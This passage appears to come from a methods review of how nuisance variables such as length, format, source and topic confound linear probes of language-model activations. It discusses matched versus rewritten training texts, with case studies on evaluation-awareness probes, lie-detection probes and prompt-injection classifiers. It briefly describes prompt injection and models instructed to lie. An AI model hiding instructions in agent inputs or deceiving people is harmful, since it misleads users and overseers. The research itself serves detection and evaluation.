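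Klein evaluated the probes themselves on four pairs of target and nuisance variables. In restaurant reviews, the target is sentiment about the service and the nuisance is sentiment about the food. In short biographies, the target is whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance is gender. The other two pairs use the Amazon reviews, where the target is negative sentiment and the nuisance is either negation or first-person wording, such as "I" and "my".

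For each pair, Klein drew training sets of 2,000 texts, half with the concept and half without. He set $\rho$, the probability that the nuisance label matches the concept label, to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. At 0.5, each of the four label combinations has 500 texts, the same balance that exact matching on this nuisance would give. Exact matching would discard 80% of a dataset with $\rho = 0.9$, but Klein had enough texts of every kind to keep the size constant, so his results show the benefit of balance without the effect of training on fewer examples.

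The experiments used activations from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the tokens of each text at seven layers. The probes at each layer were a difference of means, five logistic regressions with different penalty strengths, and four versions of partial least squares, which builds a direction from the components that covary most with the label. This gave 70 probes for each pair and model.

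His measure of nuisance sensitivity uses edited texts. Let $x'$ be a text $x$ after an edit that changes only the nuisance, to the value that usually accompanies the concept in the training data. Then

$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{\text{mean}\big[s(x') - s(x)\big]}{\Delta_T},$$

where $s$ is the probe's score and $\Delta_T$ is the average difference in score between texts with and without the concept, measured on balanced data. Edits in the opposite direction count with the opposite sign. A value of 0 means no net shift, and a value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as a change of class would. Two language models screened the edits. As a check, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06.

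The table gives the range of $\mathrm{CF}_N$ among the near-best Qwen probes, those with an AUROC within 0.01 of the best.

| Target and nuisance | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.7$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.46 to 0.89 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.01 to 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.05 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.00 |
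| Sentiment and first person | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.03 |

At $\rho = 0.9$, nine service probes had AUROCs statistically equivalent to the best probe's 0.966, but their sensitivity to food ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. Rewriting what a review says about the food moved all nine probes' scores more than halfway towards the other service class. Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC would not reliably reduce this sensitivity, because the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across models and pairs.

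A probe can become sensitive to a nuisance that is not naturally related to the concept. Negation is about twice as common in negative Amazon reviews as in positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). Yet when Klein gave both attributes a correlation of 0.9 with the concept in the training data, the typical probe was more sensitive to first-person wording (0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06). Researchers should therefore check which attributes correlate with the concept in their own datasets, including attributes that seem irrelevant to it.

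With balanced training data, the net shift was at most 0.08 in either direction for three of the four pairs. Sensitivity to food fell a great deal but did not always disappear, ranging from 0.02 to 0.28 for Qwen and from −0.10 to 0.08 for Gemma. Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out in these averages. For a typical Qwen probe, editing the food opinion moved the service score by 0.25 of the class gap in one direction or the other, although the net shift was only 0.07. Balancing removed a consistent shift towards one answer, but the food opinion still affected the scores of individual reviews.

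The best AUROC for service fell from 0.966 to 0.924 with balanced data. Only part of this drop can count as a loss, because Klein tested each probe at the correlation it was trained on, so the probes trained at a correlation of 0.9 could use information about the food to predict service more accurately.

The effect is clearer in Klein's experiment on detecting toxic comments, where the nuisance was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The best Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.932 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.829 at 0.5. Klein then tested the near-best probes only on comments where the two labels disagree, meaning toxic comments that mention neither group and harmless comments that mention one. The probes trained at 0.9 had AUROCs of 0.35 to 0.41, worse than guessing, because they ranked harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments about anything else. Those trained on balanced data had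 AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.83. This test is harsh because it contains only texts for which the nuisance predicts the wrong label, but it uses real comments, so it does not depend on the quality of any edits.

Klein also tried to repair probes without changing the training data. He estimated the difference the nuisance makes to the activations within each class, projected it out, and then fitted a logistic regression. The table compares the sensitivity of three logistic probes on Qwen, from one training sample each.

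| Target and nuisance | Ordinary, $\rho = 0.9$ | Nuisance erased, $\rho = 0.9$ | Ordinary, $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Toxicity and group mention | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Balanced data did better than erasure except for negation, where every value is close to zero. Erasure needs the same nuisance labels as matching but keeps all the texts, so it may be the better choice when matching would discard most of them. A less demanding option is to train many ordinary probes and choose the one that does best on development texts whose two labels disagree. For the three pairs in which the usual choice was sensitive, this lowered $\mathrm{CF}_N$ by 0.02 to 0.15 and reduced AUROC by at most 0.012 on average.

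### Predicted and measured sensitivity

If the concept and nuisance directions are equally long, Klein's $\mathrm{CF}_N$ for a difference-of-means probe equals $(c+b)/(1+bc)$, the quantity derived earlier, where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions and $b = 2\rho - 1$. When the directions are orthogonal and $\rho = 0.9$, the formula gives 0.8. Klein measured about 0.75 in simulated activations, but most of the values for real text are far lower.

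One likely reason is that many nuisances move the activation less than the concept does. If the directions are orthogonal but differ in length, the prediction becomes

$$b\,\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2},$$

so a nuisance half as strong as the concept gives 0.2 instead of 0.8. Adding or removing an "I" probably changes an activation much less than turning praise into a complaint.

On balanced data, the first formula reduces to $c$, which is 0.65 to 0.83 for service and food. Klein found that the geometry predicted how sensitive a difference of means is to food, with an average error of 0.11.

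The near-best probes were much less sensitive, at 0.02 to 0.28. This fits the earlier result that linear discriminant analysis avoids most of the overlap when there is little noise. With noisier simulated activations, Klein found that logistic probes also picked up the overlap. As he increased the cosine, their sensitivity rose by more than 0.8, while their AUROC changed by at most 0.03. So when the concept and the nuisance are closely related, researchers training on balanced data still have a reason to prefer logistic regression to a difference of means, but they can't tell from accuracy whether it has helped.

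### Prompts matched on length

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) matched natural texts before training a probe to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers have looked for this ability with probes that separate benchmark questions from users' requests. However, benchmark questions also tend to be longer and to follow a fixed format, such as a question with four lettered options.

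She took evaluation prompts from three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) and deployment prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. The median length was 248 characters for evaluation prompts and 113 for deployment prompts. She divided the evaluation prompts into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of deployment prompts for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. This amounts to one-to-one coarsened exact matching (CEM) with length as the only covariate.

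Devbunova then trained a logistic probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. It classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the users' requests. To see what it had learned, she had another language model rewrite users' requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluation. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. The matching had balanced length, but format still predicted the label almost perfectly, and the probe relied on it.

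The rewritten prompts also needed checking, because the rewriting model had filled in an answer in some of them. With those answers present, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed them, the figure rose to between 94% and 95%. The filled-in answers had hidden much of the probe's dependence on format.

A test set that other researchers use for such probes has a similar flaw. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined 400 prompts in which the evaluation class consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment class of real requests. Length alone separates the classes with an AUROC of only 0.595, so matching on length would change little. A classifier that uses only which words occur reaches 0.993, helped by words such as "choice" in one class and "write" in the other. In a set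 of harmful and harmless instructions, length alone reaches 0.799 and the word classifier again reaches 0.993. Some of the words that separate these instructions must express the harm itself, so the word classifier's score there reflects both harm and nuisance differences.

### Text source as a remaining nuisance

Devbunova's remedy was to cross format with context. She trained a second probe on four groups of prompts.

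| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | ShareGPT requests, rewritten |
| Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual dialogues | ShareGPT requests |

MuTual is a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue. On held-out prompts, the new probe classified 7.2% of the rewritten requests as evaluation, down from 94.5%. It correctly classified 98.5% of the benchmark questions and all of the MuTual lines. Format no longer predicted the label, and the probe stopped relying on it.

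Devbunova concludes that this probe learned context rather than format. However, every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT and no evaluation prompt does, so the label can still be predicted perfectly from the source. ShareGPT users may favour certain subjects and phrases that survive the rewriting, and the probe could have learned those. The held-out prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts, so a probe that detects source would do just as well on them.

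The result for MuTual makes this more plausible. The probe classified every MuTual line correctly, although the first line of a dialogue contains little to show that it belongs to a test, and Devbunova herself treats these lines as an approximation. The probe presumably relied on the dialogues' style or length. Devbunova had matched only the original two groups on length. The MuTual lines are shorter than the prompts in those groups and the rewritten requests are slightly longer, so the deployment prompts are longer than the evaluation prompts in both formats.

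Devbunova also ran the probe on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. The probe wrongly classified all of them as deployment. Harmful requests can look just like something a user would write, so perhaps no probe could detect from the text that they belong to a test. However, these were her only evaluation prompts from outside the training sources.

Matching on source is impossible here because no source contains both kinds of prompt, so there is no overlap. Devbunova would have needed a source with both, such as users who wrote some requests to test a chatbot and others to get help. The earlier studies of film quotes and Wikipedia discussions could hold source fixed because each film and each talk page supplied both classes.

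### Pairs on the same topic

Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) matched on topic in *CG-Probes*. To screen patients' questions to a cancer centre's website, they graded queries from 0 to 2 for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity. Their probes are differences of means computed on query embeddings rather than on activations inside a language model.

The researchers sorted 79,658 Czech queries into clusters by topic so that the probes would not simply learn to tell topics apart, such as liver metastases and parking. They then subtracted a grade-0 query's embedding from that of a grade-2 query on the same topic. If a grade-2 query had no partner, they subtracted the average embedding of the grade-0 queries in its cluster. If the cluster had no grade-0 queries, they used the average of all grade-0 queries. This keeps every grade-2 query, though some matches are looser.

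| Attribute | Grade-2 queries with a partner | Variation in scores explained by topic | Effect of changing the grade, relative to a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 79% | 12% | 3.7 times |
| Psychological urgency | 54% | 22% | 6.2 times |
| Topic sensitivity | 0% | 81% | 1.9 times |

The last column comes from a topic-matched test. The researchers compared how far a probe's score moves when a query's grade changes but its topic does not, and how far it moves when they only paraphrase the query. Both urgency probes' scores moved far more with the grade than with paraphrasing, and they moved in the right direction in 94% to 99% of cases. For the sensitivity probe, the figure was only 78%. It had no matched pairs, and for 82% of its grade-2 queries the researchers had to subtract the overall average, which mostly represents administrative questions. They conclude that it learned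 to separate clinical from administrative subjects.

The contrast between the rows is what one would expect if topic matching works, but the comparison is not controlled, because the researchers did not train any of the three probes both with and without matching. Topic sensitivity is also a property of the subject, so any good probe's scores for it would vary with topic. The researchers could not find a sensitive and an insensitive query in the same cluster for the same reason that someone studying hostility towards a group cannot match on mentions of the group.

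Source is again a possible nuisance. The search logs contained only 30 queries at the highest grade of either kind of urgency, and the researchers kept them all for evaluation. A language model wrote the highly urgent training queries by rewriting real ones, with instructions to keep their length and style. A probe could therefore have learned to detect generated text. The medical-urgency probe probably learned more than that, because a probe that only recognised generated text could not have ranked real queries. On 90 real queries, its agreement with two oncologists was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it was about the same on generated queries.

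Pairs can be matched even more closely, so that only the words that express the concept differ. Noël placed the same task text inside different introductions, six that present it as a test and six that present it as ordinary use. He computed a difference-of-means direction for each of the 36 pairings of a test introduction with an ordinary-use one. Directions computed for the same pairing on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairings averaged only 0.37.

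The task text is the same in every pair, so it cannot explain this disagreement. Each direction reflects the wording of the two introductions. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all combinations, and nearly all the rest was specific to one introduction or the other. Changing the wording can reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of Qwen model, the correlation between size and the probe's test score was 0.94 with one deployment introduction and −0.82 with another, and both used the same test introduction.

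In causal inference terms, "being told that this is a test" is a treatment with many versions, and each pair can be used to estimate the effect of only one. A researcher who wants to capture the general concept needs many different wordings, because adding tasks with the same introduction does not add versions. Matched natural texts have an advantage because a thousand toxic comments by different people already express toxicity in many ways.

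### Matching the baseline instead of the training data

Researchers can also leave the training data unmatched and use matching to decide what accuracy would be surprising. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model's output layer develops during training. This layer has one vector per vocabulary token, and the model multiplies each vector by the final activation to score how likely that token is to come next. The researchers trained probes on these vectors to recognise 35 word categories, such as animal nouns.

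A probe for animal words might succeed because these words differ from other tokens in frequency or length. To test this, the researchers also trained probes to recognise random sets of tokens matched to a category on such attributes, which they call metadata. The tokens in a random set share no meaning, so a probe can recognise them only from the metadata or by chance. In the small model Pythia-160M, 33 of the 35 category probes did better than 95% of these controls by step 512 of training, and all 35 did by step 1,000.

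The researchers added two further controls, a probe given only the metadata and one trained on labels shuffled among tokens with similar metadata. They also kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" together when splitting the tokens into training and test sets, for the same reason that matched pairs of comments belong in one fold. Grouping the variants lowered the median accuracy at the end of training from 0.874 to 0.841, where chance is 0.5.

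Matched controls support a narrower conclusion than matched training data. They show that the vectors contain information about meaning beyond what the metadata can explain, but not that the probe ignores the metadata, because the category probe still trains on unmatched tokens and may give frequency a large weight. For toxicity, a researcher could draw random groups of comments with the same lengths and topics as the toxic ones and check how well a probe separates each group from the remaining comments. If these probes do almost as well as her toxicity probe, she has little evidence that it detects toxicity.

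In a separate analysis of how the model chooses between two answers, such as "is" and "are", He and colleagues used a caliper. They kept only pairs of answers whose vectors differed in length by a factor of at most 1.65, because a longer vector can raise its token's score for reasons unrelated to grammar.

### Probes for lies and injected instructions

In data for truthfulness probes, the nuisance can coincide completely with the concept. If a model always answers honestly, the correct answer and the answer it gives are the same, so a probe trained on its activations could learn either one. Here $\rho = 1$, and two of the four combinations of concept and nuisance are empty, so no examples can be matched. When labelled examples of deception exist, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends training truth probes on honest and deceptive contexts together, which fills the empty combinations.

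Deceptive contexts can introduce a nuisance variable. Researchers often produce lies by instructing the model to deceive, and then train the probe to separate honest from deceptive instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a control experiment with inserted responses that stated no value, so the lying label was the same throughout. Probes still separated the two kinds of instruction. A high AUROC on such data may therefore show only that the probe detects the instruction. Separating lying from the instruction to lie would require examples in which the model lies without being told to and examples in which it is told to lie but tells the truth.

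*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) removes confounders by constructing the data instead of matching it. Its probe is trained on simple facts about city locations, translations from Spanish and chemical element symbols, with each topic in three equally weighted formats. This resembles Devbunova's crossed design, but uses simple statements instead of natural prompts.

Devbunova's length bins are the closest these experiments come to the methods social scientists use on documents. Neither Devbunova, Klein, nor Řeháček and colleagues used propensity scores or matched natural texts on several attributes at once. These studies therefore did not test matching on a long list of covariates, as social scientists do, or the heavy loss of examples that comes with it.

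*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing the same classifier with and without matched examples. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. In the usual training data, harmless examples differ from attacks in position and content, and none has the attacks' formatting. For each attack that uses a formatted template, the paper adds a clean twin to the training data, with the same surrounding material but no injection. It also adds harmless requests with the same position and formatting as an attack.

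Adding these examples raised the median AUROC over six models for telling an attack from its twin from 0.92 to 0.98. On applications that were new to the classifier, it rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and "Plain", another measure where higher is better, fell from 89 to 58. The matched examples also enlarged the training set, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

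## Matched natural texts compared with rewritten texts

The clean twins in the prompt-injection data are closer to their attacks than any text a researcher could expect to find, because someone built them from the material surrounding the attacks. This also works for other concepts. For example, a person or a language model can rewrite a toxic comment so that only its toxicity changes, instead of a researcher searching for a harmless comment that resembles it. The result approximates a counterfactual, the text as it would have been without the treatment.

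| | Found pairs | Rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Attributes the researcher measured, and whatever correlates with them | Everything the rewriter leaves alone, whether or not anyone listed it |
| Naturalness | Both texts are natural | At least one text is artificial |
| Coverage | Only texts that have a partner | Nearly all texts, unless the rewriter fails or declines |
| Cost | Labels for every nuisance and a large pool of texts | One or two rewrites per text, and checks on them |
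| Typical artefact | Leftover differences, such as source | Traces of the rewriter, such as corrected spelling |

In the simple model of activations, a perfect rewrite differs from its original by exactly $u$, the effect of the concept. Two matched natural texts differ by $u$ plus a term for every other attribute that isn't the same in both. Real rewrites are imperfect, so they also differ from their originals by extra terms that the rewriting introduces.

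### What a rewriter changes unasked

Suppose a language model writes harmless versions of 1,000 toxic comments. Every harmless text in the dataset is then generated, and every toxic one is human-written. If $g$ is the direction that separates generated from human text, the difference-of-means probe is $u - g$. A researcher can easily end up with such data, since many language models will make a toxic comment polite but may refuse to do the reverse.

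Rewriting in both directions puts equal numbers of generated texts in each class, so $g$ cancels, but it only halves the imbalance in anything the rewriter corrects. For example, if 30% of the toxic comments and 10% of the harmless ones contain typos, and the rewriter fixes every typo in the texts it rewrites, then 15% of the finished toxic class and 5% of the finished harmless class have typos.

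Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this bias with a reward model, a model that scores a chatbot's answers. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel, which should not affect the score, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower its score by two points.

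To correct for this, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite the review a second time so that it began with a vowel again, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites were free of typos and scored −5.6. Across the dataset, the estimate from single rewrites became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

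The double rewrite works if the unrequested changes are the same in both directions and their effect adds to that of the attribute. If the rewriter shortens comments when it makes them polite and lengthens them when it makes them toxic, the two versions will still differ in length. The double rewrite also means that a probe is trained only on rewritten text. Cost is a minor obstacle, as Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

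### How often edits fail

Klein checked the edits he used to test his probes. These edits were meant to change the nuisance and keep the concept, the reverse of what a training pair needs, but they can go wrong in the same ways. Two language models judged each pair without being told which text was edited. They accepted an edit if the nuisance had changed, the concept had not, and the text had not lost fluency or changed meaning in another major way. For the Amazon reviews, Klein used a word list to check the change in the nuisance, and the models also had to judge the opinion equally strong in both texts.

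| Edit | Number judged | Accepted by both judges | Synonym replacements accepted in similar texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in biographies | 1,561 | 93% | 60% |
| First-person wording in Amazon reviews | 1,083 | 68% | 69% |
| Negation in Amazon reviews | 1,427 | 58% | 69% |
| Opinion of the food in restaurant reviews | 210 | 41% | 44% |
| "Christian" changed to "Muslim" | 400 | 29% | 43% |
| Muslim or LGBTQ terms changed to Christian or straight ones | 762 | 13% | 43% |

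Human writers made the restaurant edits, the swaps of group names followed a fixed rule, and a language model made the rest. The last column shows how strict the judges were. They rejected between 31% and 57% of edits that replaced a neutral word with a synonym, which should do no harm. Compared with these synonym replacements, the first-person and restaurant edits were about as good, the negation edits somewhat worse, and the swaps of group names much worse.

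The restaurant reviews also had labels from human annotators, which Klein used to check the judges. Together, the judges rejected 84% of the edits that had failed according to the human labels. Of the edits they accepted, 94% were correct, compared with 83% before filtering. But they also rejected half of the correct edits, so filtering rewrites can discard as many examples as matching does. The remaining edits may also be the easy ones.

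The judges still accepted some faulty edits. When Klein planted errors in Amazon edits that the judges had already accepted, the judges missed 6% to 8% of reversed opinions and 16% to 18% of opinions that he had made clearly stronger or weaker. Two other language models read a sample of the accepted edits, and one marked 12% of the negation edits as wrong while the other marked 22%. These rates are rough because the sample had only 50 negation edits. Most of the errors were in edits that added a negation, such as one that turned "one-of-a-kind" into the weaker "not ordinary". Since these errors depend on the direction of the edit, rewriting twice would not cancel them.

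### Training an embedding on rewrites

*Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches to estimate how much a concept, such as the quality of service in a restaurant review, affects a classifier's predicted star rating. A language model can rewrite a review so that it describes better service, but doing this for every explanation is slow. Gat, Calderon and colleagues therefore used ChatGPT's rewrites to train an embedding in which the nearest real review is a good substitute for a rewrite.

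For example, a review might praise the lobster and the decor but complain about a rude waiter. Training the embedding to recognize a good substitute that describes better service requires four kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The same review with a friendly waiter |
| Match | Another review that praises the food, decor and service |
| Wrong counterfactual | The same review with the decor left out and the waiter still rude |
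| Wrong match | Another review that complains about bland food and noise |

ChatGPT writes the two kinds of counterfactual. Small classifiers sort the real reviews into matches and wrong matches by predicting each review's opinion of the food, service, ambiance and noise. Training should place the four kinds of text at increasing distances from the original, in the order of the table. For a set $A$ that should be closer to the review $x$ than a set $B$, the loss is

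$$\mathcal{L}(x, A, B) = -\log \frac{\sum_{a \in A} e^{s(x,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A} e^{s(x,a)/\tau} + \sum_{b \in B} e^{s(x,b)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. With one text in each set and $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is 0.13 if $a$ has a similarity of 0.8 and $b$ of 0.6, and 2.13 if the similarities are the other way round. Four sets form six pairs, and the full objective adds up the losses for all six.

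Gat and colleagues evaluated the method on restaurant reviews that human writers had edited to change one opinion. They treated the difference between a classifier's predictions for the original and edited reviews as the true effect, and measured how far each method's estimate was from that effect. The table averages three distance measures over 24 kinds of edit and five sentiment classifiers.

| Substitute for the human edit | Error with one substitute | Error with ten |
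|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewrite by ChatGPT, given three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Match in the trained embedding | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Match on the other predicted opinions | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Match in an off-the-shelf sentence embedding | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Random review with the desired opinion | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Match on a propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |

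The trained embedding beat the other kinds of matching, but rewriting was far more accurate. The main limit was the pool of about 730 real reviews. When the researchers added the human edits to the pool, the embedding's error fell to 0.09. In another test, they matched tweets only with tweets about a different subject, and the trained embedding was only slightly better than a random choice.

The rewrites also contributed less than one would expect from the design. An embedding trained only on matches and wrong matches, without any of ChatGPT's texts, had the same error of 0.52 on the original pool. The rewrites helped only when the pool contained near copies of the review, which are rare in natural data. Most of the improvement over an off-the-shelf embedding therefore seems to come from labels for the other opinions, which correspond to nuisance labels in a probing dataset.

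Finding matches for 100 reviews took 0.27 seconds, while generating rewrites with ChatGPT took about 250 seconds. The claim that matching is up to 1,000 times faster is based on these times. The difference matters to a company that has to explain predictions all day, but less to someone who builds a probing dataset once and can usually wait.

### A benchmark that reverses the ranking

These scores date from 2023, and matching does better in a later benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026). They generated three datasets, on workplace violence, disease symptoms and job applications. They wrote equations for how the concepts influence one another, and GPT-4o turned each set of concept values into a text of about 300 words. To make a counterfactual, they changed one concept, recomputed the concepts that depend on it, and generated the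 text again with the same template and fictional author.

Rewriting had an average error of 0.55 against these counterfactuals, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method. That method uses an encoder fine-tuned to predict the same label as the classifier under study. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on the restaurant reviews because they are good at imitating how people edit short texts. In their own data, the counterfactuals and the candidates for matching both come from the process that generated the texts.

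Each benchmark may therefore favour the method that most resembles how its reference texts were produced. The size of matching's advantage over rewriting also depends on the model under study. The best matching method had an error of 0.16 when the classifier was itself a fine-tuned encoder, but 0.48 when it was GPT-4o, against 0.58 for rewriting. Probing an existing language model is closer to the GPT-4o case. A similar fine-tuned encoder had done no better than random matching on the restaurant reviews, so success on one benchmark is weak evidence of success on another.

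In a probing dataset, an encoder fine-tuned to predict toxicity would again pair toxic comments with borderline harmless ones.

### Finding spurious words with matched sentences

Matched natural texts can also reveal nuisances that nobody thought to list. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, noticed that a sentiment classifier learns to treat "Spielberg" as a positive word because reviewers tend to like his films. They looked for such words by checking whether the label changes when a different word appears in the same place.

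For each sentence $s$ that contains a word $w$, they removed the word and embedded up to five words on either side. They then searched the other sentences for the most similar context without $w$, and called that sentence $s^*$. With labels $y$ of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the estimated effect of the word over $N$ sentences is

$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \ni w} \left(y_s - y_{s^*}\right).$$

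The method matched a sentence about a film "under the direction of Spielberg" with one that had "Kevin" in the same place, and both were positive. It matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that" with "it's rare to see a movie that", which came from a negative review. If all 20 sentences with "Spielberg" are positive and so are 18 of their matches, $\tau_w$ is 0.2. If all the sentences with "refreshing" are positive and all their matches are negative, $\tau_w$ is 2.

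Some words have no good matches, so the estimated effect alone was not a reliable way to identify spurious words. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier to separate spurious words from genuine ones, using the estimated effect, the similarity of the matches and a few other features. They labelled between 113 and 264 words in each of four datasets, all chosen because they correlated strongly with the class label. The classifier's AUROC on these words ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. Close matches were among the best signs of a genuine word, and many errors involved genuine words too rare to have good matches.

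They then deleted the words that this second classifier scored as most likely to be spurious. Performance improved by up to 20% for film reviews and 30% for Kindle book reviews on sentences where a spurious word points to the wrong label, such as a negative review that mentions Spielberg. It fell by about 20% on sentences where the spurious word points to the right label.

A researcher can't delete a word from a probe, because a probe's inputs are activations. But she can use the method to screen her training data and then match on the words it flags. The method wouldn't find nuisances such as length, which don't depend on any single word.

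### Training on one and testing on the other

Rewriting is easiest when a few words express the concept and the rest of the text makes sense without them, as with the rude waiter. It is also the only option when no source contains both classes, or when a cell has too few natural texts. In the four-cell example, a language model could write more long political harmless comments, but it should then write as many toxic ones, so that whether a comment was generated does not predict its label.

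Natural pairs are preferable when the concept runs through the whole text, or when changing it would change what the text claims, as with most swaps of group names. Natural pairs also express the concept in more varied ways. But to find them, the researcher needs a large pool of texts labeled for the nuisance variables.

The kind of pair she doesn't train on makes a useful test, because the two kinds tend to have different flaws. Suppose she trains on toxic originals and harmless rewrites, and that $u$ has length 1 and $g$ is orthogonal to it with length 2. The probe $u - g$ separates the members of a rewritten pair by 5 units but those of a natural pair by only 1, so four fifths of the separation on rewritten pairs came from the rewriter's style. Conversely, a probe that learned subject or source from natural pairs can't use either to separate rewritten pairs, whose members share both.

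Both directions have precedents in Devbunova's test on rewritten prompts and Řeháček and colleagues' test on real queries.

Testing a probe on rewritten pairs won't expose a flaw that those pairs share with the natural pairs it was trained on. For example, if toxic comments contain more typos than harmless ones, a probe trained on natural pairs may learn to detect typos. If the rewriter corrects typos in the harmless versions, this probe would still pass the test. Rewriting the test texts twice removes typos as a clue.

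Accuracy can also drop because edits failed or because the natural examples are harder. To check for this, the researcher can train a second probe on the same kind of pair as the test set. If that probe also does poorly on new pairs of this kind, the test is probably hard or badly labelled. If it does well, either the first probe learned a nuisance feature or its training texts lacked some of the ways the test texts express the concept. Reading the pairs that the first probe gets wrong should help to show which.
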